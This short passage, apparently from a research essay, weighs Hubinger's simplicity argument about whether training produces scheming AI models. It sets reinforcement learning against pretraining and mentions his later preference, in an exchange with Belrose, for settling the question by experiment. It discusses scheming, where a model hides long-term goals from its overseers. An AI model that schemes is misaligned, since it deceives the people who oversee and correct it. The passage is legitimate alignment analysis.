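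Hubinger's argument from simplicity assumes low path dependence, but he names reinforcement learning as a setting where path dependence is especially common. He expected ordinary language-model pretraining to be less likely to produce schemers, because its goal of predicting text is so simple. The simplicity argument is therefore weakest for the kind of training most likely to give a model long-term goals. In the later exchange with Belrose, Hubinger said he had become more optimistic about settling the question with experiments than with theory.
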